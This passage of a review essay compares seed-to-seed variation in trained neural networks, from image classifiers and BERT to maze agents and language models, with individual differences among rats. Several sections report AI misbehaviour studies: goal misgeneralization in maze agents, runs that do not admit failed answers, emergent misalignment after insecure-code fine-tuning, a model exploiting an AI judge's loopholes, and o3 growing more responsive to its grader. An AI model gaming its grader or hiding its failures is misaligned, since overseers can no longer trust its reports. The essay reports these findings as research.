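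Jordan's results also show that networks can differ without having a tendency comparable to sign-tracking, in which a rat's behaviour on one trial predicts its behaviour on the next. Fully trained classifiers disagree about many individual images. About 64% of the runs misclassified one test photograph and 39% misclassified another, but a run's failure on one was almost no help in predicting whether it would fail on the other. Copies of BERT that rely on shared words do have a comparable tendency, because they repeatedly fail on the same kind of sentence.

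### What the copies have in common

Some of a network's internal structure can stay similar when it is retrained. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 million parameters (adjustable weights) from four seeds, changing both the initial weights and the order of the data. They measured how much each of the model's 16 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, contributed to predicting different pieces of text. They then drew a map that placed pieces of text close together if the predictions depended on the heads in similar ways. In all four runs, the same kinds of text ended up in the same parts of the map, and the maps developed similarly over training.

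This is evidence against the idea that each seed produces a completely different network. But it comes from only four runs of a very small model, compared largely by looking at the maps. The comparison also used text like the training data, where one would expect the runs to agree because training rewards them for the same predictions. Runs could have very similar maps and still differ on a separating test.

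Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where in the network McCoy and colleagues' copies differ. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-sharing sentences and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. When the join was in the first three-quarters of the network, the hybrid did the ordinary task almost as well as the originals. When it was later, joining a good copy to a bad one significantly reduced accuracy, while joining two copies from the same group barely reduced it. The copies had apparently built up much the same information about the sentences, and differed in how their last few layers used it. The compatibility of the early layers is unsurprising, since all the copies started from the same BERT.

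### One task, two rules

In natural language, it is hard to know exactly which rules fit the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used an artificial task in which two rules fit perfectly. A small language model has to turn a statement into a question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, is to move the auxiliary of the sentence's main verb.

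Both rules give the right answer for every question in the training data, but they give different answers for statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A network tested only on such statements scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule.

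The clause "who doesn't sing" is a centre embedding, a clause that comes between the subject and its verb. Qin and colleagues could not include such sentences among the training questions, because they would have shown which rule was right. But the networks also learned to copy statements, and the researchers could use any sentences for that task. They trained networks from 50 seeds on each version of the data, and every network scored 100% on ordinary questions. When the copying task contained no centre embeddings, or when the researchers left the task out, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had a centre embedding, most of the networks learned it.

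The copying task involves no question formation, so it doesn't directly reward either rule. Qin and colleagues argue that a network can predict the words of a simple sentence from their neighbours, but to predict a sentence with a centre embedding it has to track which verb belongs to which subject. Once it has learned this, it can use the same structure to form questions. The data therefore affected how likely a network was to learn each rule, which matters for forecasting, and the seed determined which rule it learned when both remained possible.

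To measure how settled each run was, Qin and colleagues tested it on the separating statements every 2,000 steps during training. They then calculated its total variation, which is the average size of the change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/*T*) × the sum of |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|

Here *T* is the number of tests and Acc*ₜ* is the accuracy on test *t*, as a proportion. A run that stays at 0% has a total variation of 0, and a run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6. Training lasted 300,000 steps, or about 150 tests, so a run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.007. A low total variation therefore means that a run's accuracy does not keep swinging, but the run may still have changed rules during training.

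Qin and colleagues then made five versions of the data with different proportions of centre-embedded and simpler statements in the copying task. In all five, the stable runs finished at about 0% or about 100%. When the data contained a substantial mixture of the two kinds, some stable runs ended with one rule and some with the other. More runs were also unstable, and these tended to finish in between. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed throughout. A second task, in which networks changed verbs from the past to the present tense, gave similar results.

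The connection between stability and commitment may come partly from how accuracy works. A network that strongly favours one rule can change a good deal internally before any of its answers change, while a small internal change can flip many answers in a network that is nearly balanced between the two rules. This would make committed runs look steadier even if their weights were moving just as much.

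A run can also be stable without settling on either rule. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues used only centre-embedded statements in the copying task and varied the number of sentence structures. With fewer than 5 structures, networks were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, many runs swung back and forth, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

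### Uncommitted runs and intermediate rats

The runs that never settle can be compared with intermediate rats, but this comparison is an inference from separate experiments, since Qin and colleagues do not discuss rats. In both, excluding the intermediate cases makes the two groups look much more distinct. Qin and colleagues point out that accuracy in their experiments divides clearly into two groups only when they exclude the unstable runs.

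An intermediate score may mean different things in rats and networks, however. An intermediate rat usually makes both responses during a single cue, whereas an uncommitted network may follow mostly one rule at one point in training and mostly the other thousands of steps later. The intermediates in Meyer and colleagues' experiments remained a distinct group over 22 days of training, which suggests that they are more stable than the uncommitted networks. But a group's average can stay the same while its members' scores rise and fall. Calculating the total variation of each rat's daily scores would show whether intermediates change more than other rats. If they were steady, they would have more in common with the networks that memorised a few structures, which are stable and apply a rule only some of the time.

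The networks and the rats also split into groups in a similar way. When Qin and colleagues used the original version of the data, every run followed the linear rule for a time, and some later began to use the hierarchical one. Most of Meyer and colleagues' rats favoured the food cup on the first day, then divided over the next few days. In both cases, an early test would have found much less variety than a later one.

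### When runs form clusters

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question task with 80 seeds and twice as much training. Six-layer networks trained mostly on centre-embedded statements fell into two clusters, with most runs scoring 100% and some scoring 0%. Three-layer networks formed a single cluster at around 70%. Zhao and colleagues think these smaller networks could not learn either rule fully. Two distinct types may therefore appear only in learners that can fully adopt either solution.

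Clusters can also be an artefact of scoring, as when counting "cow" and "camel" labels hides a continuous quantity. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by using the loss, which reflects how much probability a network gives to the right answer, not just whether it gets the answer right. The runs still formed more than one cluster, and the team confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution.

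They also used clusters to explain why larger networks sometimes seem to acquire an ability suddenly. They taught networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size of network. Most runs either did well or failed, and the share that did well rose gradually with size. If this share were 30%, 45%, 55% and 70% at four successive sizes, the most common result would switch from failure to success between the second size and the third, although the share would have risen by only 10 percentage points. Someone who trained one network at each size would probably see a sudden jump, and a different seed might put it at a different size. The smallest networks never succeeded, however, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks passed a minimum size.

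Zhao and colleagues also found clusters in a larger language model, but these are less like the two types of rat. In each of 80 runs, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, to random weights, then trained the model further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data was multiple-choice questions, some runs learned to give answers in the required format and others scored close to zero. The low-scoring runs failed at the task because they couldn't produce valid answers, whereas sign-trackers and goal-trackers both get all their food. A version of the model three times the size, trained on the same data, had no failing cluster.

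Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used a different method to find clusters among McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT. A trained network is a list of weights, so one can blend two networks, *A* and *B*, by averaging their weights as *αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*, where *α* runs from 0 to 1. If every blend does about as well as the originals, the two networks are in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If the blends do worse, there is a barrier between the networks. Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.40 and 0.44. Without a barrier, the halfway blend should have a loss of no more than 0.42, so if its loss is 0.60, the barrier at that point is 0.18 high.

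Juneja and colleagues used only the ordinary task to measure the largest barrier along any part of the line between each pair of copies, then sorted the copies into clusters by these barriers. Most copies in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while most in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The barriers on the ordinary task therefore largely predicted how a copy would do on the separating test. Networks trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed clusters of this kind.

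Networks can rely on different features without a barrier between them. In the linear cow-and-camel model, the training loss depends only on *u* + *v*. If an animal classifier and a background classifier have the same sum, every blend of them has that sum too, and therefore the same loss. A small disturbance could then shift a network from one towards the other without raising the loss. A barrier would resist such a shift, so Juneja and colleagues' result suggests that the tendencies in BERT are harder to change than those in the linear model.

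However, copies near the boundary between the clusters behaved somewhat like those on the other side, and the two clusters also differed slightly in accuracy on the ordinary task. Juneja and colleagues note that image classifiers generally seem to end up in a single basin, at least once researchers match equivalent neurons. Separate basins are therefore one way for seeds to produce different tendencies, but they may not be the usual way. As with the rats, whether the individuals look like types or a continuum depends on the task and the measure used.

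### Initial weights or the order of the data

A seed usually controls several things at once, and McCoy and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the classifier's initial weights or the order of the examples mattered more. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that the only randomness in their training runs was in how the examples were grouped into batches. They fine-tuned image networks, using identical pretrained weights in every run, to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same, and then tested them on three unfamiliar kinds of object.

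They trained each network five times. In one setup, four runs scored close to 100% on most of the unfamiliar objects, while the fifth did much worse on all three kinds. In another setup, with a different network and different training pictures, three runs generally scored above 80% and two did much worse on all three kinds. Five runs are far too few to estimate the odds of each outcome, and the runs didn't divide as consistently in any other setup. But the results suggest that the order of the data alone can determine whether a network finds a general solution. Runs that did badly on one kind of object also did badly on the others, so this difference was more general than those D'Amour and colleagues found between stress tests. This is probably because all three sets of objects tested the same rule.

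Jordan's review of earlier work shows that researchers disagree about whether initial weights or data order usually matters more. Jordan also repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, in which changing a single bit in the initial weights made the resulting networks disagree as much as changing every source of randomness. On this view, training amplifies small disturbances, and their source matters little. But the experiment measured disagreement on ordinary images, so it does not show that changing one bit would be enough to change which rule a network adopts.

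The effect of a random seed also depends on the stage of training at which it is used. When D'Amour and colleagues compared their five pretrained versions of BERT, fine-tuned copies of the same version tended to rely on gender stereotypes to a similar degree, most clearly in a task that required working out whom a pronoun referred to. The pretraining seed thus shifted the range of likely outcomes, and the fine-tuning seed determined where in that range a copy ended up. Rat colonies similarly differ in their average score, but each contains a variety of individuals. McCoy and colleagues, whose copies all came from one pretrained BERT, may therefore have seen only part of the variation that chance can produce.

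### Stability while training continues

In a simple retest, a network's tendency is stable only because its weights are frozen, whereas a rat keeps learning during every session. Networks that are still training are therefore a fairer comparison.

By that standard, only some networks are stable. Qin and colleagues' committed runs kept following the same rule through repeated weight updates, while other runs continued to swing widely long after their training loss had levelled off. The unstable runs still answered ordinary questions correctly, so those questions did not reveal the instability. A network can therefore be fully trained by the usual measures before it has settled on one of two rules, and in that case its final tendency depends partly on when the researchers stop training.

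Juneja and colleagues followed networks through fine-tuning on the duplicate-question task and found that stability depended on how close a network was to the centre of its cluster. Those near the centre moved further in as training went on. Among the networks that relied on shared words, those near the edge sometimes drifted towards the cluster that used word order.

The way researchers train networks may exaggerate late stability. Qin and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so a network could change less near the end of training than earlier. Experimenters impose no such schedule on rats. But the reduction cannot fully explain the stability, because some runs kept fluctuating despite it.

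These experiments also kept the training data the same, so they correspond to a rat that meets the same lever and food every day. Iliescu and colleagues set a harder test by swapping the levers, and only the rats' visits to the food well adjusted quickly. The equivalent for networks would be to train a group of runs until they consistently followed different rules, change the data for all of them, and see which runs changed their behaviour and how quickly.

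## Reward-trained agents and language models retrained with different seeds

Reinforcement learning is closer to the rat's situation than supervised learning is. Researchers show a supervised network the right answers, whereas a rat behaves in some way and food arrives. In reinforcement learning, the network, called an agent, chooses actions, and training makes actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers can also watch where an agent goes, as they can with a rat.

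### A yellow line and a yellow gem

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) devised the maze test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In this test, an agent that has learned to reach a yellow line chooses between a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, their agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. If its designers wanted it to collect lines, this is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that fitted the training reward but was not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

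Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw when they repeated the experiment. The software shrank each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent received it. This erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so the agent could often see only the gem. They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent in it took 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

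They tested each agent on the same 1,000 unfamiliar mazes and measured its capability and preference. Capability is the average number of steps an agent takes to reach an object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. Preference is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches one of the two objects first. An agent that heads straight for the gem will sometimes walk over the line by accident. To measure how often this happens, they gave an agent a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of mazes. An agent that pursues only the gem should reach it first about 80% of the time, so they count 80% as a full preference.

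With 1,000 mazes, chance adds a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points to an agent's preference. Large differences between these agents are therefore real, unlike most of the differences in accuracy between Jordan's image classifiers.

The formula (preference − 0.5) / 0.3 puts agents on the same scale as rats. Preference here is the share of mazes in which an agent reaches the line first. This index is only an illustration, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not use one like it. An agent scores +1 if it reaches the line first in 80% of mazes, 0 at 50% and −1 at 20%. An agent at 71% scores 0.7, which would make it a "line-tracker" by the cut-off of 0.5 that Meyer and colleagues used for rats. An agent at 62% scores 0.4 and would be an intermediate.

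An intermediate score means something different for agents than for rats. A rat can make both responses during one cue, but a maze ends when the agent reaches either object. An agent that scores 0 may be going to whichever object is nearer. An agent that wanders at random will also score about 0, so the index is informative only for agents that still reach their targets quickly.

### The same hundred agents on different tests

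Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, changing only the seed between agents. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but were just as quick. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most were still quick. When the line was blue, some agents became much slower.

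Using only the red line would have suggested that nearly all the agents go by colour, but the green line revealed differences between them. Langosco and colleagues' finding that seeds made little difference may therefore be true of the red line without being much evidence of how alike their agents were. Similarly, sign-trackers and goal-trackers in Meyer, Cogan and Robinson's experiment behaved alike when the cue was a tone.

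The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose rests on the separate colour channels in which an agent receives each picture. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | a line | a line |
| Red line | a line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | a line |
| Yellow gem | a gem | a gem |

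In training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that learns to use only the green channel cannot detect a red line, so when it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour to shape. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects and may go to the line, which looks like a preference for shape. An agent that uses only the red channel will do the reverse.

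Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents misgeneralize mainly through colour, but the table suggests that shape matters too. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses that channel and ignores shape should have no preference between them. Many agents preferred the green line, so they probably used its shape or something related to it, such as its size.

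The two researchers suspected that the textures had caused the difference between the red and green tests, because the textures' colours are unevenly spread across the channels. So they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. These agents' results with red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference.

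They then checked whether an agent's preference for the green line over the red line predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. It should, because an agent that relies on the green channel can't detect the red line in either test. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second, which was less than they had expected. Other explanations could also account for this result, because the red line appears in both tests and anything that led some agents to avoid red lines would produce a correlation.

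Some of the remaining variation looks like a real preference for shape. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned about both shape and colour. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the goal. They expected these agents to agree, but the agents again split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. They could not explain this result, which means the seed must affect more than the choice of channel.

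### When the seed matters

The effect of the backgrounds fits the linear cow-and-camel model, in which the seed stops mattering after enough training if one feature is more conspicuous than the other. Red and green are equally easy to detect against a black background, and the agents divide. Textures probably make green easier to use than red, which would explain why most agents trained on textures went to the gem when the line was red.

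Brown and Young (2026) used a similar idea in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* to predict what agents will pursue. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. In the 108 agents they analysed first, shape generally had more influence than colour, and features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second.

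In Brown and Young's model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and a more salient feature gains value faster and counts for more. In the simplest version, if shape is twice as salient as colour, training adds four times as much to the object's value through shape as through colour. The same arithmetic favoured the conspicuous background in the cow-and-camel model. Brown and Young's model predicted agents' choices fairly well from their training history alone, including for kinds of training that hadn't been used to fit it. But they trained each agent with only one seed, so when a prediction fails, they can't tell whether the model is wrong or the seed made that agent unusual.

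### One agent in 512

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, so agents have more ways to find the goal. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were in a single channel, and Agent-2505 had no colour preference but did well on every test.

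These agents came from a search through 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and such a search would find something unique in almost any population. Luck in testing can't explain a strong preference over 1,000 mazes, so Agent-439's behaviour is real. Its frequency is very uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

Agent-439 may be an extreme case of reliance on the blue channel, which varies among all the agents, rather than a separate type. A yellow line doesn't appear in that channel but a white gem does, so an agent that relied almost entirely on blue would behave as Agent-439 did.

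### Reward models that differ only in seed

The earliest large experiment of this kind with language models studied reward models, which estimate how much people would like a piece of text. Developers use these estimates as the reward when training other models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

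On familiar kinds of text, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They differed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select text. In one test, a language model wrote several answers and the researchers selected the one that a reward model scored highest. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave that answer a higher score than reward models from different pretraining runs did. The reward models also agreed less as the researchers trained a language model to score well on one of them, especially reward models from different pretraining runs.

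Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, in both summarisation and helpfulness tasks. This rate may overstate how much the models differ, because a tiny difference in scores can change the top response when several are about equally good. The effect of shared pretraining is better evidence because it shows that some of the disagreement is systematic.

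The reward models also shared defects. Eisenstein and colleagues tried combining the scores of five reward models so that one model's mistake would count for less. This helped, particularly when the five came from different pretraining runs, but it did not remove errors that all five shared. For example, language models they trained to write factually accurate summaries learned to write summaries that were too short. Retraining with new seeds will not reveal such a defect, because every run has it.

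### Whether a model admits that it failed

The most thorough experiments on language models concern reporting failure, a behaviour that does not affect the reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 135 of which ended with a report that the attempt had failed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning with different seeds. They did the same with a model from another family, and ran a separate experiment on a much larger model that they only instructed to report failures.

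| Model | Training runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

For the smaller Qwen model, the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs was 19 percentage points. Each run produced at least about 240 failures in the test, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 points at most. The average hardly changed, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below, so the average does not show how much individual runs changed.

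This resembles the rat experiments more closely than the mazes do. A failed answer gets no reward whether or not the model admits the failure, just as a pellet arrives whether the rat is at the lever or the cup. The difference also shows up on the same kind of puzzle used in training, so Feng and colleagues did not have to separate two features that had gone together there.

Learning can still affect a behaviour that earns no reward. In the method Feng and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to a puzzle, and training makes every word in the better answers more likely and every word in the worse ones less likely. An admission of failure therefore tends to become less likely along with the rest of the failed answer. In a small pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding admissions from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 points on average, but larger experiments did not show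 that shielding reliably made the runs more alike.

Another experiment suggests that the runs diverge because training does not specify when to admit failure. Feng and colleagues taught models to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to say it. After reinforcement learning, some runs never used the phrase and others used it up to 90% of the time. The researchers then marked each prompt A or B and taught the models to use the phrase only for A. Halfway through training, all 20 runs followed the rule, and 19 still did at the end.

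The size of the effect varies between models. Nineteen runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model differed even more in how often they admitted failure, with a standard deviation of 28 points, but they also differed more in how many puzzles they solved. In smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models, the runs differed less.

These tendencies also seem less settled than those of rats. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run halfway through training and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness in its answers. The continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, and the typical standard deviation was 10 percentage points. The runs' earlier rankings also only weakly predicted their later ones, whereas the rats studied by Patitucci and colleagues had highly consistent scores from one two-day block to the next.

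### Making runs more alike

If training leaves a behaviour free to drift, keeping the model near its starting point should reduce the variation. Feng and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model on failed answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 19 points to 9, but the model also solved fewer puzzles. Part of the reduction came from slower learning, since runs without the penalty also differed less at the point in training when they solved as many puzzles as the penalised runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

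*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated robots. The agents estimate the value of each possible action and choose each one with a probability proportional to exp(value / *α*), where *α* is called the temperature. A low temperature can turn a slight disagreement about values into opposite behaviour. If one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.8 and another values them at 0.8 and 1.0, then at a temperature of 0.05 the first run takes the first action 98% of the time and the second run takes it 2% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 55% and 45%.

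Hussing and colleagues' method raises the temperature wherever two estimates within the same run disagree and lowers it as they converge. Across 18 tasks, it made runs far more alike without reducing final performance, though it slowed learning somewhat. They compared the agents only in situations that arise in the task, so the agents might still diverge on a separating test.

### Genes, environment and chance

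In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the seed changed both an agent's initial weights (its "genes") and its training mazes (its "environment"), so the results can't show how much each contributes to the agent's preference. Researchers could test this directly by training several agents from each of many sets of initial weights, using different mazes, and calculating how much of the variance in preference lies between the sets.

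Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment is close to this design. Reward models from the same pretraining run, which are like siblings, agreed with one another more than with models from other runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which two learners have the same experience but different starting points. The researchers trained two versions of one language model, saved at different stages of its training, on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the effect of an experience depends on the learner, as it does in animals with different genes.

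The comparison with rats is weaker for maze agents. Their initial weights are random, not inherited, and agents with neighbouring seeds are no more closely related than any others, so Gileta and colleagues' method of estimating heritability from shared genetic variants has no counterpart here. The differences in environment are also slight. The same generator produces all the mazes, so the differences between them are more like those between two rats' random waits between trials than those between two suppliers' nurseries.

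The comparison also leaves out a third source of variation. Feng and colleagues' runs diverged even though they started with identical weights and the ten continuations also shared half of their training. Runs can diverge even with the same seed, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. When Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% across six runs. Repeating a run with the same grouping gave an identical result all five times they tried it.

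Small chance differences can grow in reinforcement learning because an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences next. If it happens to succeed in one way, it will try that way more often and learn more about it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained a small language model to satisfy an AI judge with exploitable weaknesses. Once the model began to exploit one weakness heavily, that strategy crowded out the others, so each run yielded only one or two strategies. The researchers had planted phrases in the training examples to make certain strategies more likely, so the result does not show how often this happens naturally.

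Rats could also form habits from early accidents, so a comparison with animals needs to account for chance during learning as well as genes and environment.

### Fine-tuning that changes a model's character

Feng and colleagues tested models on the kind of puzzle the models had trained on, while other researchers have studied how narrow training affects behaviour outside the training task. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and measured how much worse the insecure-code copy's answers were on a 10-point scale. The difference was statistically significant with both seeds in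 two models and with only one seed in three.

The division into affected and unaffected runs comes partly from the significance threshold, much as the division into types of rat comes partly from the cut-off. One of the three models that had a significant effect with only one seed still had a difference of 1.34 points with the other. That is larger than both differences in one of the two "consistent" models, which were 1.02 and 1.21. The results therefore don't show that the three models became misaligned with one seed and stayed aligned with the other.

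All five models also had the larger difference with the same one of the two seeds. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 16, so something the seed fixed for every model, such as the order of the examples, may have mattered. Seeds can also affect timing. In one model, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Two runs can therefore differ at a given step because one is further along in the same change.

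Other results suggest that seeds matter less when the training data push strongly in one direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, and the widest range between seeds was 0.73 to 0.82. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that learned a narrow task equally well without becoming as broadly misaligned, but they found no strong examples. They tested schedules rather than seeds, but if several very different solutions had been easy to reach, some of these runs would probably have found them.

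### Few runs of large models

It is unclear whether larger models vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions diverged early in training, then slowly became more alike again in larger models but not in smaller ones. However, this result concerns next-word prediction, which the models are directly trained to do. Eisenstein and colleagues found that larger reward models from different pretraining runs still disagreed, and Feng and colleagues' larger models still differed widely in how often they admitted failure.

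With only a few runs, even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs of a model rewarded for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of behavioural dependence. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a model with 35 billion parameters succeeded on 42%, 43% and 44% of unfamiliar tasks. These runs may still have differed in other ways, since Feng and colleagues' runs differed far less in success than in whether they admitted failure.

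For the most advanced models, there may be only one run to study. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined a version of OpenAI's o3 at several stages of reinforcement learning to test whether it was learning to do whatever it believed its grader would reward, which is a proxy for what its designers want. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader favours one style of code and the developer favours another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. For example, if the first copy used the first style 80% of the time and the second copy used that same style 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

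The gap tended to grow over training. The measurements all come from a single training run, so they show a trend within one individual but not whether a second run would have become equally responsive to the grader.

The main reason for the shortage is the amount of computation required. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents would have taken about two weeks to train on one GPU. In the original mazes, which are still tiny by the standards of language models, the same experiment would have taken more than two years. Each new seed takes as much computation as the first, and repeating a model's whole history means pretraining it again. *SHARD* (2026) reports that its researchers could not afford to retrain every model with several seeds, so they sampled five sets of answers from the same trained models instead. This measures how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but not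 how much a retrained model would differ.

Most researchers who do repeat their runs save money by repeating only the last stage of training from a shared pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that these researchers, like McCoy and colleagues, see only part of the variation between seeds.

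## A model that turns rats into sign-trackers or goal-trackers with one parameter

Retraining experiments show how far networks diverge, but they rarely show what causes a particular run's outcome. Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) proposed a specific mechanism for rats in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*. Their simulated rats all have the same two learning systems and differ mainly in how much each system influences their choices.

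### Planning and feature values

The simulation reduces a trial to a few steps. When the lever appears, the simulated rat goes to the lever, goes to the cup or explores. It engages with whatever it has reached, and then the lever withdraws and the pellet drops. A rat at the cup can eat at once, but a rat at the lever has to walk to the cup first.

One of the two systems is model-based, meaning that it learns a map of the task and plans with it. The map consists of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the estimated probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward expected immediately. After each step, the system updates both:

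- for the transition that occurred: *T* ← (1 − *α*)*T* + *α*
- for the other transitions from the same situation and action: *T* ← (1 − *α*)*T*
- for the reward: *R* ← *R* + *α*(*r* − *R*)

Here *r* is the reward received and *α* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The system then looks ahead to calculate the value of each action, and subtracts the value of the best one to get the action's "advantage":

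- *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × the sum over *s*′ of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
- *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − max *Q*(*s*, *a*′)

The discount rate *γ* makes delayed food worth less. With *γ* at 0.8 and a pellet worth 1, going to the cup has a value of 0.8², or 0.64. Going to the lever first takes one more step, so its value is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The cup's advantage is 0 and the lever's is about −0.13, so a rat that only planned would goal-track.

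The other system is model-free, so it has no map and learns values by trial and error. Most model-free systems store a value for each situation or for each action in it. This one stores a value *V* for each object, such as the lever or the cup. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the object that an action is directed at, the system calculates a reward prediction error *δ*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and uses it to adjust that object's value:

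- *δ* = *r* + *γ* max *V*(*f*(*s*′, *a*′)) − *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))
- *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) ← *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) + *αδ*

The middle term adds to the outcome the value of the best object the rat can turn to next, which is how the lever gains value from the food that follows it.

Since the value belongs to the object, what the rat learns about the cup at one time applies at all times. The lever is present only when food is coming, but the cup is always there, and rats sometimes check it between trials and find it empty. Lesaint and colleagues represent these checks by multiplying *V*(cup) by (1 − *u*) before each trial, where *u* is larger if the rat checks more. The cup therefore tends to end up with a lower value than the lever, even though the food arrives in the cup.

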